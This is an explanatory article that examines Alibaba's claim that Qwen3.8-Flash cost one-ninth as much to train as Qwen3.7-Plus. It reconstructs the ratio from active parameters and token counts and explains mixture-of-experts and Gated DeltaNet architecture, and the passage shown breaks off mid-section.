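# Alibaba's claim that Qwen3.8-Flash cost one-ninth as much to train as Qwen3.7-Plus

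## What Alibaba announced, and the terms needed to follow it

The Chinese e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba develops Qwen, a family of large language models, the type of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants. On 26 August 2026, Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Flash and said it had cost about one-ninth as much to train as Qwen3.7-Plus, an earlier and larger model with similar performance.

Training is the long computation that turns a network of arbitrary numbers into a working model. For a large model it can take thousands of specialised chips weeks, so cutting its cost to one-ninth would matter to any developer. *Alibaba Releases Smaller, Cost-Effective Qwen AI Model* (2026), a Bloomberg story published by Deccan Chronicle, described Alibaba as China's biggest spender on AI, with a pledge of more than 380 billion yuan ($57 billion) over three years.

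### The claim and its wording

Alibaba made the claim at length in a Chinese press text. The financial news service 华尔街见闻 published the opening at 20:41 that evening in *阿里千问Qwen3.8-Flash发布并开源*. 凤凰网科技's *阿里发布Qwen3.8-Flash，开源下一代Qwen4模型架构雏形* (2026) followed at 21:03 with nearly the same sentences, and attributed the cost figure to Alibaba. 紫牛新闻, a Jiangsu newspaper's site, carried the whole text in *全新架构，极致性价比！阿里千问Qwen3.8-Flash发布并开源* (2026). All three outlets repeated the same company statement, so their agreement is not additional evidence for the claim.

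Alibaba worded the claim in two ways. Near the top of the text, it said training cost had fallen by "nearly 90%" compared with Qwen3.7-Plus. Further down, it said it had completed the training with one-ninth of the resources and cut the cost by 90%. A cut to one-ninth is a reduction of 88.9%, so "nearly 90%" is accurate and 90% is rounded up.

Alibaba's one-ninth figure is a ratio of two amounts of computation, although the words "cost" and "resources" suggest money, or chips and the hours they run. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qiu, Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the Qwen team's technical report dated 31 August, gives the figure in its abstract as "roughly 1/9 the training FLOPs". A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication, and developers measure the size of a training run by counting them. Later, in a passage on training stability, the report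 uses "training cost" for the same ratio. Neither the press text nor the technical report gives a sum of money, a number of chips or a number of hours for either model.

English-language coverage repeated the company's claim. OODA Loop's *Alibaba’s Qwen launches Qwen3.8-Flash AI model with lower training costs*, which appears to reproduce Reuters's story, cites a Qwen statement on social media and gives the figure as "about one-ninth of the training cost". Bloomberg reported, citing the company, that the new design significantly reduces the cost of both training and inference (running the finished model).

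The price of inference is separate from the cost of training, though the two are easy to confuse. Alibaba announced a price of 1 yuan (about 15 US cents) per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and 3 yuan per million of output. By the next day, the prices on Alibaba's own platform were lower, at 0.8 and 2.7 yuan, according to 新浪网's *Qwen3.8-Flash上线千问AI平台* (2026). These prices don't show what training cost, because a developer can set prices below cost or well above it.

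### Two names for one design

Alibaba opened its press text by saying it had released and open-sourced Qwen3.8-Flash. The model whose weights people can download is Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Alibaba named only in the last paragraph. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and publishing them lets anyone run the model on their own machines.

The Qwen team describes Qwen3.8-Flash as "the official version based on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next", with additions such as built-in tools and the ability to take in a million tokens at once by default. This description is in the model card, the text that accompanies the download on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. SautronH20 reposts the card in *Lexia.V0.05*. Customers reach Qwen3.8-Flash, the production version, through Alibaba's API, the interface other programs use to send it requests. The team presents Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as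 an experimental preview of the design planned for Qwen4, the next generation. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-GGUF*, another copy of the card, cites the team's blog post, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next: A New Architecture, Towards Ultimate Cost-Efficiency*.

News reports confused Qwen3.8-Flash with the downloadable model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Bloomberg called the downloadable model Qwen3.8-Flash. OODA Loop used the right names but gave Qwen3.8-Flash a default capacity of 262,144 tokens, which the model card lists for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The confusion probably matters little for the cost claim. Alibaba applied the one-ninth figure to Qwen3.8-Flash in its press text and to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in its technical report, and if one model builds on the other, they share the expensive part of the training. Any further training for the production version would add to that cost.

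Alibaba had used the word "Next" before, for Qwen3-Next, which it released in September 2025, also as a preview of a new design. That design became the foundation of Qwen3.5 five months later. The Qwen3-Next release also came with a large cost claim, which the Malaysian newspaper The Star reported under the headline *Alibaba releases record-setting next-generation Qwen3 model to cut costs by 90%* (2025). The research firm SemiAnalysis identifies four changes in the new model from Qwen3.5 and the Qwen3-Next line, and treats it as a descendant of that line. Alibaba therefore overstated the difference in its 2026 press text, which described the new architecture as completely different from every earlier Qwen model.

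### How a language model is trained

A parameter is a number that training adjusts. For example, a formula that estimates the price of a flat as *a* times its floor area plus *b* has two parameters. Fitting it to past sales means finding values of *a* and *b* that keep the errors small. A language model is a far more complex formula with billions of parameters. A model with more parameters is generally more capable, as The Star put it in 2025, but also takes more computing power to train and run.

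The formula measures text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. "Retraining" might become "re", "train" and "ing". Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, and a larger vocabulary encodes the same text in fewer tokens. When Alibaba enlarged its vocabulary from 150,000 to 250,000 entries for Qwen3.5, encoding became 10 to 60% more efficient in most languages, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5*. Token counts are therefore comparable only between models that split text the same way. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a vocabulary of 248,320, almost the same size as Qwen3.5's. If Qwen3.7-Plus also kept the Qwen3.5 vocabulary, a third as many tokens means roughly a third as much text.

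Pre-training is the first stage of training and usually the longest. The developer runs the model over a very large body of text, and at each point the model computes a probability for every possible next token. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" a high probability. The training program then compares the prediction with the actual next token and slightly adjusts all the parameters in the direction that would have improved the prediction.

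The loss measures error in this process. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. A model that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on that token, and one that gave it 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. Developers average the loss over many tokens, and lower is better. Some of the mid-sized experimental models in the technical report finish with losses near 1.6, which corresponds to a typical probability of about one in five for the correct token. Qiu and colleagues call a drop of only about 0.01 substantial.

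Towards the end of pre-training, the Qwen team trains the model on much longer inputs, a phase it calls continued pre-training. For Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the final part of that phase used about 200 billion tokens, in sequences of 256,000 tokens.

Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant. If a user types "How do I sort a list in Python?", a base model may well produce more questions like it, because web pages often contain lists of questions. Post-training turns it into a model that answers. The developer trains it further on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. Qiu and colleagues report the one-ninth ratio in their comparison of base models. In its press text, Alibaba gives the same fraction for Qwen3.8-Flash, a finished product that has also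 been through post-training.

Both models in the comparison use a mixture-of-experts design. An ordinary network uses every parameter to process every token. In a mixture of experts, large parts of the network consist of many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Each mixture-of-experts layer in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 512 experts. The router selects ten for each token, and one more expert handles all tokens.

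The active parameters are the ones used to compute a given token. Suppose a model has eight experts of one million parameters each, plus one million parameters that every token uses. It has nine million parameters in total, and if the router picks two experts for each token, three million are active. The total affects how much the model can store and how much memory it needs. The active count largely determines how much arithmetic each token requires, so it affects the cost of training much more than the total does. Developers often put both numbers in a model's name. When Alibaba Cloud released the first Qwen3-Next model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, it explained that only 3 billion of the model's 80 billion parameters are active.

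The sizes that Alibaba gives for the two models are these:

| | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Qwen3.7-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 125 billion | 397 billion |
| Active parameters per token | 6 billion | 17 billion |
| Additional lookup table | 51 billion | none |

The lookup table holds values for short sequences of tokens. The model fetches only a few entries for each token, so the table makes the model larger but adds very little computation. The table's 51 billion parameters are in addition to the 125 billion. A component that predicts several tokens ahead adds another 4 billion, bringing the full model to about 180 billion.

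Excluding the table, about 4.8% of the new model's parameters are active for any token, compared with 4.3% for Qwen3.7-Plus, so the new model is no sparser. It needs less arithmetic per token because it is smaller throughout, at a little under a third of the size.

### Which model Qwen3.7-Plus is

Alibaba compared Qwen3.8-Flash with a model from Plus, a separate and larger product line that it sells as a hosted service, rather than with an earlier Flash model. Qwen3.7-Plus seems to be closed, since Qwen's list of open releases on GitHub goes from Qwen3.6 to Qwen3.8 without any Qwen3.7 model. Outsiders can download Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and count its parameters, but they have to rely on Alibaba for Qwen3.7-Plus's parameter figures of 397 billion and 17 billion.

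The open model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has the same two figures. Alibaba released it on 16 February 2026 and sold it in hosted form as Qwen3.5-Plus. The technical report comes close to treating this model and Qwen3.7-Plus as the same one. Qiu and colleagues call the predecessor "the previous generation's 397B-A17B flagship" in the introduction, where they cite the Qwen3.5 announcement for it, and call it Qwen3.7-Plus in the results.

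Qwen3.7-Plus may be the February base model with new post-training. Companies often release new versions that way because it avoids repeating pre-training, the expensive stage, and Alibaba attributed most of Qwen3.5's post-training gains over Qwen3 to more reinforcement learning. But the matching sizes only show that the two models probably have the same design. Alibaba could have trained a new model of that design from scratch, or continued pre-training the February model on new data.

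Alibaba has not made clear whether Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.7-Plus share a base model, and the published scores do not settle the question. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, Alibaba gave the Qwen3.5 base model 88.61 in February and the Qwen3.7-Plus base model 90.43 in August. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, the scores were 57.96 and 48.42. On MATH they were almost equal, at 74.14 and 74.38. If the tests were identical, the base models must be different. But a fall of more than nine points on SuperGPQA from one version to the next is odd, and a change in the test procedure could explain it equally well.

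The answer affects the one-ninth figure because the ratio depends on how many tokens Alibaba counts for Qwen3.7-Plus. If Qwen3.7-Plus shares a base with the February model, the count is the number of tokens in the February run. If Alibaba instead continued pre-training from the February model, it could have counted only the added tokens or the total from both runs. Using the total would make Qwen3.8-Flash look cheaper.

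## How one-ninth is calculated

The one-ninth figure is the product of two fractions. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses about a third as many parameters per token as Qwen3.7-Plus, and Alibaba trained it on about a third as many tokens. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* lists these fractions side by side but contains no formula connecting them. The obvious starting point for reconstructing the calculation is the estimate that most developers use for training computation.

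### The standard estimate

The estimate is

C = 6 × N × D

where C is the training computation in FLOPs, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at the US company OpenAI used it in a 2020 study of how a model's loss falls as developers add parameters, data and computation.

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. Most of a language model's parameters are weights that multiply the numbers passing through a layer. Suppose a layer has three inputs and two outputs, and so six weights. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, the program multiplies each weight by one input and adds the result to a running sum. That is two operations per weight, or 12 for the layer.

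Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change. The program starts from the error in the prediction and goes back through the layers. In each layer, it calculates how the error depends on the layer's inputs, so that it can continue to the previous layer, and how the error depends on each weight, so that it can adjust the weight. Each of these two calculations takes 12 operations, the same as the forward pass. Including the forward pass, the total for the layer is 36 operations, or six per weight.

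N counts only active parameters, because the experts that the router skips for a token do no arithmetic for it in the forward or backward pass. The calculation therefore doesn't include the two models' total sizes or the new model's lookup table.

The formula is an approximation that leaves out the computation needed to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the input, and to update the parameters after each batch of text. Both are usually small on the short sequences that make up most of pre-training.

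### A third of the parameters and a third of the tokens

For every trillion tokens, the formula gives 3.6 × 10²² FLOPs for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, with its 6 billion active parameters. For Qwen3.7-Plus, with 17 billion, it gives 10.2 × 10²². If D is the number of tokens for Qwen3.7-Plus and the new model had a third as many, the ratio of the two runs is

(6 × 6 billion × D/3) ÷ (6 × 17 billion × D) = 6/17 × 1/3 ≈ 1/8.5

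The constant 6 and D both cancel. The ratio would be the same if each parameter really took seven or eight operations per token, as long as the number was the same for both models.

Rounding 1/8.5 to "roughly 1/9" is fair, because the inputs are rounded too. The figure of 6 billion active parameters could mean anything from 5.5 to 6.5 billion, and 17 billion could mean 16.5 to 17.5 billion. With exactly a third of the tokens, the saving could be anywhere from 7.6-fold to 9.5-fold. The token fraction is also approximate. If it were 31.5% instead of 33.3%, the reconstructed ratio would be almost exactly one-ninth.

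Using a smaller model cuts the computation by a factor of 2.8, and training it on less text cuts it by a factor of 3, so the two contribute about equally. If training Qwen3.7-Plus took 100 units of computation, training the smaller model on the same text would take 35, and cutting the text to a third would bring that down to 12.

Alibaba's press text, as 紫牛新闻 printed it, credits the lower cost to a complete renewal of architecture and training, and describes the new components. It does not mention that the model was trained on less text. The new components affect the formula only through the number of active parameters. Any developer can cut training computation to a ninth by training a smaller model on less text, but would normally expect a worse model. Alibaba's claim is unusual because Alibaba says the new model is about as good as Qwen3.7-Plus, and the new design matters to that part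 of the claim. Qiu and colleagues credit the design's lower loss with letting the model match Qwen3.7-Plus at a ninth of the cost.

The two runs also used nearly the same number of training tokens per active parameter, a ratio developers often use to describe a run. The ratio was about 6% lower for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next than for Qwen3.7-Plus, because active parameters and training tokens shrank by almost the same factor. The Qwen team held the ratio at 300 in its experiments with the lookup table.

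Alibaba's text collection for Qwen3, an earlier generation, contained 36 trillion tokens, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Next*. If Qwen3.7-Plus had trained on that many, it would have seen about 2,100 tokens per active parameter. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next would have trained on 12 trillion, or 2,000 per active parameter. Alibaba thus reduced active parameters and training tokens by similar proportions. It could have used the same total computation in other ways, such as training a model with 2 billion active parameters on all 36 trillion tokens.

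### Operations, chip-hours and money

Alibaba's ratio compares the number of operations used to train each model. "Training cost" can also mean the chip time those operations take, the price of that chip time, or the price of the whole project.

Developers measure chip time in GPU-hours. A GPU is the kind of chip that does most AI training, and a GPU-hour is one chip in use for one hour. The conversion from FLOPs is

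GPU-hours = C ÷ (operations per second achieved × 3,600)

A chip runs well below the maximum speed in its specification because it spends part of its time waiting for data. Its utilisation is the fraction of that maximum it achieves. At 40% utilisation, a chip with a maximum of 1,000 trillion operations per second would need about 25,000 GPU-hours to train Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on a trillion tokens, compared with about 50,000 at 20% for the same number of FLOPs.

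The cost of the final training run is the number of GPU-hours times the price per GPU-hour. That price depends on the type of chip and on whether the developer rents or owns it. The cost of the whole project also includes salaries, experiments, failed runs and post-training. Using one-ninth of the FLOPs cuts the cost of the final run to one-ninth only if utilisation and the hourly price are the same for both models, and the same ratio doesn't necessarily apply to the project's other costs.

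Alibaba's figures for Qwen3-Next, the 2025 model, suggest how far FLOPs and GPU-hours can diverge. The company made that year's claim in GPU-hours. Alibaba Cloud compared Qwen3-Next, which has 3 billion active parameters, with two Qwen3 models, and said it had trained the new one on 15 trillion of Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens. If both older models trained on all 36 trillion, the formula gives these results:

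| Qwen3-Next compared with | FLOPs, by the formula | GPU-hours, according to Alibaba |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (3 billion active parameters) | 42% | less than 80% |
| Qwen3-32B (32 billion, all active) | 3.9% | 9.3% |

The new model used one twenty-sixth of the operations that Qwen3-32B did but one-eleventh of the chip time, so each operation took roughly 2.4 times as long. The active parameter counts are rounded and the formula is approximate, so the true factor may differ somewhat, but rounding alone can't explain a gap this large.

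The gap is probably smaller for the 2026 pair, Qwen3.7-Plus and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Both are sparse, with 4 to 5% of their parameters active, so much of the loss in GPU utilisation should affect both and cancel out. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-Next differ more, because Qwen3-32B uses all its parameters for every token, which suits GPUs well, while Qwen3-Next is very sparse.

### Why chip time may not fall ninefold

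Several differences between the two models could still make the saving in GPU-hours smaller than the saving in FLOPs. GPUs are most efficient at multiplying large matrices, the grids of numbers that hold a layer's weights. The router in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next chooses ten of 512 experts for each token, so an average expert receives only about 2% of the tokens in a batch. A smaller model also tends to have smaller matrices, which makes it harder to keep a GPU busy.

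Communication between chips also tends to shrink more slowly than arithmetic. Developers spread the experts over many GPUs, so each token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back. Halving both dimensions of a weight matrix cuts the arithmetic to a quarter, but it cuts the data sent for each token only to half. But a smaller model also fits on fewer chips, which reduces communication.

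Some of the new components take time without adding many FLOPs. Qwen's Gated Residual design, for example, carries four parallel streams of information between layers, where an ordinary model carries one. Qiu and colleagues found that a simplified version of the design added negligible computation, and that its main overhead was memory traffic, the movement of numbers between a chip's memory and its processing units. A FLOP count doesn't include memory traffic.

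The formula omits the extra arithmetic done by the new optimiser, Muon. An optimiser is the rule that turns the results of the backward pass into new parameter values. Muon does this extra arithmetic on each weight matrix at every update, and the amount depends on the total number of parameters, including those in experts that a given token skips. According to the technical report, one matrix takes about 4 × K × (longer side) × (shorter side)² operations, where K is the number of rounds of calculation. The Qwen team used eight rounds.

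Muon seems to add little arithmetic. The team tested its training settings on a model of similar size, with 156 billion parameters, 7 billion of them active, and batches of 8.4 million tokens. Assuming the shorter side of a typical matrix in that model was 1,000, Muon needed about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per update, which is between 1 and 2% of the roughly 3.5 × 10¹⁷ needed for the forward and backward passes. Its effect on training time could be larger, because it splits the update into a long series of very small calculations, and starting each one takes longer than doing the arithmetic. The team wrote software to reduce that delay.

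Other changes could make the saving in GPU-hours larger than ninefold. The team developed faster software for Gated DeltaNet, the memory-based substitute for attention in three-quarters of the model's layers. On Nvidia GPUs, the software runs the forward pass two to three times as fast as an existing program and the backward pass about twice as fast. This reduces GPU-hours without reducing FLOPs. It would add to the saving over Qwen3.7-Plus only if Alibaba had not already used the software to train that model.

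The team's batch-size experiments also show that training runs with the same FLOPs can take different amounts of time. Developers often start training with small batches and gradually enlarge them. In a test on a small model, this took 18.8% more updates than using full-size batches from the start, although both runs processed the same number of tokens. The formula gives both runs the same cost, even though the run that started with small batches took longer.

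The net effect of these differences is unknown. Each operation in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next would have to take at least 1.7 times as long as in Qwen3.7-Plus for the saving in GPU-hours to fall below fivefold. That seems unlikely for two models with such similar designs, but a saving of anywhere from sevenfold to tenfold is plausible.

### How the wording changed

In the technical report, Qiu and colleagues give the ratio four times in FLOPs and once as "training cost". By then the second, less precise term had already spread from Alibaba's press text. The day after the release, van Weelie (2026) reported "roughly one ninth of its training cost", without a unit, in *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, an article for the consultancy DataNorth.

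Some coverage also left out the number of training tokens, which is half of the calculation. For example, 华尔街见闻's *实测比DeepSeek便宜的Qwen 3.8 Flash，卷飞了*, a hands-on test by the technology outlet 量子位, reports that Alibaba cut the active parameters to a third and the training cost to a ninth. A reader could easily conclude that the new architecture accounts for the remaining factor of three, which actually comes from training on less text.

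The ratio does not measure how long training took. A run with a ninth of the computation on a ninth of the chips would take just as long at the same utilisation. The ratio also applies only to Qwen3.7-Plus. The technical report's table of results includes another Qwen model, Qwen3.8-27B, which uses all its 27 billion parameters for every token. By the formula, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next needs a little under a quarter as much computation per token as that model. The report does not give the number of training tokens for Qwen3.8-27B, so a ratio for the full runs cannot be calculated.

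### What Alibaba has not disclosed

The technical report does not give the total number of training tokens for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next or Qwen3.7-Plus. It gives only partial counts for the new model:

- 276 billion tokens in an early stretch of training, which the team compared with two other runs
- about 2 billion for preparing the network that selects text for Qwen Sparse Attention
- about 200 billion for the final phase of continued pre-training

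These add up to 478 billion tokens, which is a minimum. The real total is probably many times higher, since the team trained even a small test model, with 0.89 billion active parameters, on 4 trillion tokens.

The report mentions Nvidia GPUs when describing software speed tests, but does not identify the chips used to train the models. Alibaba's own statement is the only source for the claim that the new model trained on a third as many tokens. Alibaba also has not published GPU-hours or prices, so any estimate of the run's cost in dollars has to start with a guess at the token count.

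## Less computation per token: sparse experts and cheaper attention

The Qwen3.8-Flash-Next model card, which Unsloth reproduces, gives the model's dimensions in enough detail to recalculate its active parameter count. The best substitute for Qwen3.7-Plus is the open Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, whose dimensions Qwen published with the weights.

Every layer of these models has two parts. An attention mechanism, or a substitute that needs less computation, brings in information from earlier tokens. A set of experts then processes each token separately. The experts hold nearly all the parameters, but the attention part determines how the amount of computation grows with the length of the input.

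### How an expert layer works

Inside Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, each token is a list of 2,560 numbers, which every layer updates. The expert part of a layer does this in four steps:

1. The router, a matrix of 2,560 × 512 weights, multiplies the token's numbers and produces one score for each of the 512 experts.
2. The program selects the ten experts with the highest scores. The other 502 do nothing for this token.
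3. Each selected expert processes the same 2,560 numbers and produces 2,560 new ones. The shared expert, which handles every token, does the same.
4. The layer adds up the ten outputs, giving more weight to experts with higher scores, and adds the shared expert's output.

The next token may go to ten different experts. Each of the 48 layers has its own router and 512 experts, so a token passes through 480 selected experts in total.

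An expert consists of three matrices. Two of them each turn the 2,560 numbers into 640. The expert uses one set of 640 to scale the other, number by number, and the third matrix turns the result back into 2,560. The number of parameters in an expert is therefore

3 × 2,560 × 640 ≈ 4.9 million

The 512 experts in each of the 48 layers together hold 120.8 billion of the model's 125 billion parameters. Each token uses ten of these experts per layer, which comes to about 2.4 billion parameters, or 2.6 billion with the shared expert. In a discussion on Qwen's download page, a user counted the parameters in the released files and also found 121 billion stored and 2.6 billion used.

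The unused experts still take up memory, because the next token might need them. In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, Nguyen and Trinh (2026) were short of memory when they used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on four small GPUs to solve the visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. They deleted the least useful experts, going from 512 per layer to 384 and later to 296. The cut to 384 made room for 1.39 million tokens of working memory, up from 0.55 million. Deleting experts saves memory but hardly any arithmetic, since each token still goes through ten of them.

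Their results also suggest that experts specialise to some extent. When they ranked the experts by importance for coding and by how often the router chose them for puzzles, they got substantially different lists. Choosing experts by frequency alone made the model less accurate.

### Where the cut from 17 to 6 billion comes from

The same calculation for the predecessor shows what changed:

| | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
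|---|---|---|
| Layers | 60 | 48 |
| Numbers per token | 4,096 | 2,560 |
| Inner width of an expert | 1,024 | 640 |
| Experts per layer | 512 | 512 |
| Experts used per token | 10 + 1 shared | 10 + 1 shared |
| Parameters per expert | 12.6 million | 4.9 million |
| Parameters in the 512 experts, all layers | 386.5 billion | 120.8 billion |
| Expert parameters used per token | 8.3 billion | 2.6 billion |

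The routing is identical, so the difference comes from smaller experts and fewer layers. Each expert has 39% as many parameters as before, and the model has 80% as many layers, so each token uses 31% as many expert parameters.

That accounts for 5.7 billion of the 11 billion active parameters that Alibaba removed. The rest come from the parts of the model that process every token. The published dimensions are detailed enough to estimate these too, in billions of parameters:

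| Active parameters | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, including the shared one | 8.3 | 2.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet layers | 5.3 | 2.1 |
| Attention layers | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Gated Residual | none | 0.6 |
| Routers | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Vocabulary matrices | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Total | 17.3 | 7.3 |

The estimate assumes that both models use separate vocabulary matrices for input and output, and that their attention layers have output gates as large as their queries. SemiAnalysis confirms from the predecessor's configuration file that that model's attention layers have such gates, but does not confirm their size.

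The predecessor's total matches Alibaba's figure of 17 billion, but the new model's total is more than a billion above Alibaba's figure of 6 billion. Excluding the vocabulary matrices brings the new model's total down to 6.0 billion, but it also lowers the predecessor's to 15.3 billion. Alibaba therefore seems to have counted the two models differently or rounded the new figure down.

The new model has 42% as many active parameters as the old one if both counts include the vocabulary matrices, and 39% if both exclude them. Alibaba's rounded figures give 35%. With a third of the tokens, the standard formula gives a 7.2- to 7.7-fold saving, compared with 8.5-fold from the rounded figures. This is still a large saving, but "roughly 1/9" looks generous. The estimate assumes that Qwen3.7-Plus has the same dimensions as the February model, which is likely but unconfirmed.

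### Why full attention is expensive on long inputs

In a full-attention layer, every token can draw directly on every earlier token. The layer computes three lists of numbers for each token, called its query, key and value. To update a token, the layer multiplies that token's query by the key of each earlier token, which gives a score for how relevant the earlier token is. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to one and takes the weighted average of the values.

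Each token is compared with every token before it, so the thousandth token needs 999 comparisons. An input of *n* tokens needs about *n*²/2 comparisons in each layer, so doubling the length quadruples the number. An input of 4,096 tokens needs about 8 million comparisons per layer, and one of 262,144 tokens, the longest that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next takes by default, needs about 34 billion.

How much this matters depends on the length of the training texts. In an attention layer of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, each comparison takes about 25,000 operations, including averaging the values. If all 48 layers used full attention, an average token in a 4,096-token text would need 2.4 billion operations for comparisons in the forward pass. The 6 billion active parameters need 12 billion operations per token, so comparisons would add a fifth. In a text of 262,144 tokens, comparisons would take 155 billion operations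 per token, 13 times as many as the parameters need.

This is why developers leave long texts until late in pre-training, and why the standard formula can omit comparisons for most of the run.

Memory is also a problem when the model is in use. The program stores keys and values in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. The cache grows with every token, and the program has to read all of it to produce the next one.

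### Gated DeltaNet

Three of every four layers in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next use Gated DeltaNet instead of attention. A Gated DeltaNet layer keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it once per token, so it does the same amount of computation for each token, wherever the token is in the text.

The memory is a matrix, S, that associates keys with values. Multiplying it by a key returns roughly the value stored under that key. For each new token, the layer computes a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*, much as attention does, and two numbers between 0 and 1: α, which controls forgetting, and β, which controls how strongly to write. It then updates the memory in four steps, which *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* gives as equations:

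1. **Decay:** S′ = α Sₜ₋₁. The whole memory fades a little. If α is close to 1, it keeps almost everything.
2. **Error:** e = v − S′ᵀk. The layer looks up what the memory already holds under the new key and subtracts it from the new value.
3. **Write:** Sₜ = S′ + β k eᵀ. It adds a fraction β of this difference to the memory, under the same key.
4. **Read:** y = Sₜᵀq. It looks up the query in the updated memory, and the answer is the output.

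Suppose the memory returns 5 for a certain key, and a new token arrives with the same key and the value 8. With α = 0.9, the stored value fades to 4.5, so the error is 3.5. With β = 0.5, the layer adds half of that error, and the memory now returns 6.25. With β = 1, it would return exactly 8. Simpler designs of this kind add each new value to the memory, which would give 5 + 8 = 13. Gated DeltaNet writes only the error, so it can correct an entry instead of adding up values under the same key.

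Each Gated DeltaNet layer in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 48 of these matrices, each with 128 × 128 numbers, so its memory holds 786,432 numbers regardless of input length. An attention layer in the same model stores 1,024 numbers per token, so it stores more than a Gated DeltaNet layer once the input exceeds 768 tokens, and about 341 times as much at 262,144 tokens.

A fixed-size memory can't hold every detail of a long text. For example, it may have overwritten a file name from 100,000 tokens earlier that the model has to repeat exactly. The Qwen team therefore keeps attention in every fourth layer, so that the model can look up individual tokens directly.

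The attention layers also need information about each token's position. A version without this information did about as well in pre-training, but after post-training it was much more likely to generate text without stopping.

Qiu and colleagues tested the mixed design by training three models, each with 25 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. One used full attention in all 28 layers. The other two used it in every fourth layer, with either Gated DeltaNet or sliding-window attention in the rest. Sliding-window attention looks only at the most recent tokens, 128 in this test. All three models trained on 400 billion tokens in sequences of 4,000 and then on 80 billion in sequences of 32,000. The results, in per cent, were:

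| | Full attention | Sliding window | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 49.40 | 45.48 | 53.98 |
| MultiPL-E (code in several languages) | 39.73 | 41.93 | 47.48 |
| EvalPlus (Python code) | 51.01 | 52.12 | 49.71 |
| Average of nine tests | 49.87 | 51.15 | 53.81 |

The Gated DeltaNet model beat full attention on eight of the nine tests and the sliding-window model on seven, so replacing most of the attention seems to have improved the model as well as reducing its computation. But some of the differences are probably noise, because the two coding tests gave opposite results and the team reports only one model of each kind. The average lead of almost four points over full attention is less likely to be noise. Qiu and colleagues caution that the comparison doesn't show which component causes the improvement.

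This explains little of the saving over Qwen3.7-Plus, because that model almost certainly used the same design. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has 45 Gated DeltaNet layers and 15 attention layers, the same three-to-one ratio. LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, a post from the developers of the serving software SGLang, says Alibaba has used the mixed design from Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8. SemiAnalysis also lists the ratio among the features the new model inherited.

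Even for a developer switching from full attention, Gated DeltaNet would save only about a tenth of the arithmetic on 4,096-token texts. The savings become large only on long texts. Gated DeltaNet also wouldn't reduce the number of active parameters, since each of its layers in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has about 58 million parameters outside its experts, compared with about 50 million for an attention layer.

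### Faster software for Gated DeltaNet

The four steps of Gated DeltaNet are hard to run efficiently on a GPU because each update depends on the one before. The usual solution is to process the text in chunks, which turns most of the work into larger matrix multiplications. FlashQLA, the Qwen team's software for these calculations, makes the chunked processing faster. Alibaba Cloud's *FlashQLA* identifies two weaknesses in an existing program.

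One is memory traffic. The existing program runs a separate small program, called a kernel, for almost every step. Each kernel reads its input from the GPU's main memory and writes its result back for the next kernel. FlashQLA combines the forward calculation into two kernels, which keep more of the intermediate results on the chip.

The existing program also leaves parts of the GPU idle when there are few sequences or heads to process, because it has to go through each sequence in order. FlashQLA can split a long sequence into pieces and process them at the same time. Processing each piece requires the state of the memory at its starting point, which normally takes extra calculation. But in many heads the memory fades enough that the program can start from an empty memory six to eight chunks early, and the error is negligible by the time it reaches the piece. Alibaba Cloud found that the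 memory faded this way in 60 to 80% of heads.

The resulting two- to threefold speedup applies only to this calculation. The experts, the attention layers and the large matrices that produce the queries, keys and values take as long as before. If the calculation took 10% of training time, doubling its speed would cut the total by 5%.

FlashQLA, which saves GPU-hours but not FLOPs, also works for the older models. Alibaba Cloud tested it on the head sizes of the Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 families, and names the 397-billion-parameter model among those it was meant to help. But if Qwen3.7-Plus reuses the base model from February, Alibaba may have done most of that pre-training before FlashQLA was ready. The new model would then have a small additional advantage in GPU-hours.

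### Qwen Sparse Attention

Gated DeltaNet is used in 36 layers, so only 12 still compare each token with all earlier ones. On 4,096-token texts, these comparisons take about 0.6 billion operations per token in the forward pass, 5% of the number that use the model's parameters. At 262,144 tokens, they take 39 billion, more than three times the number that use the parameters. Qwen Sparse Attention reduces this by comparing each token with a small selection of earlier ones. It is new in this model, unlike the mix of Gated DeltaNet and attention layers.

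A small scoring network, called the indexer, makes the selection. It has its own short keys of 128 numbers, separate from those of the attention layer. For each token, the layer works as follows:

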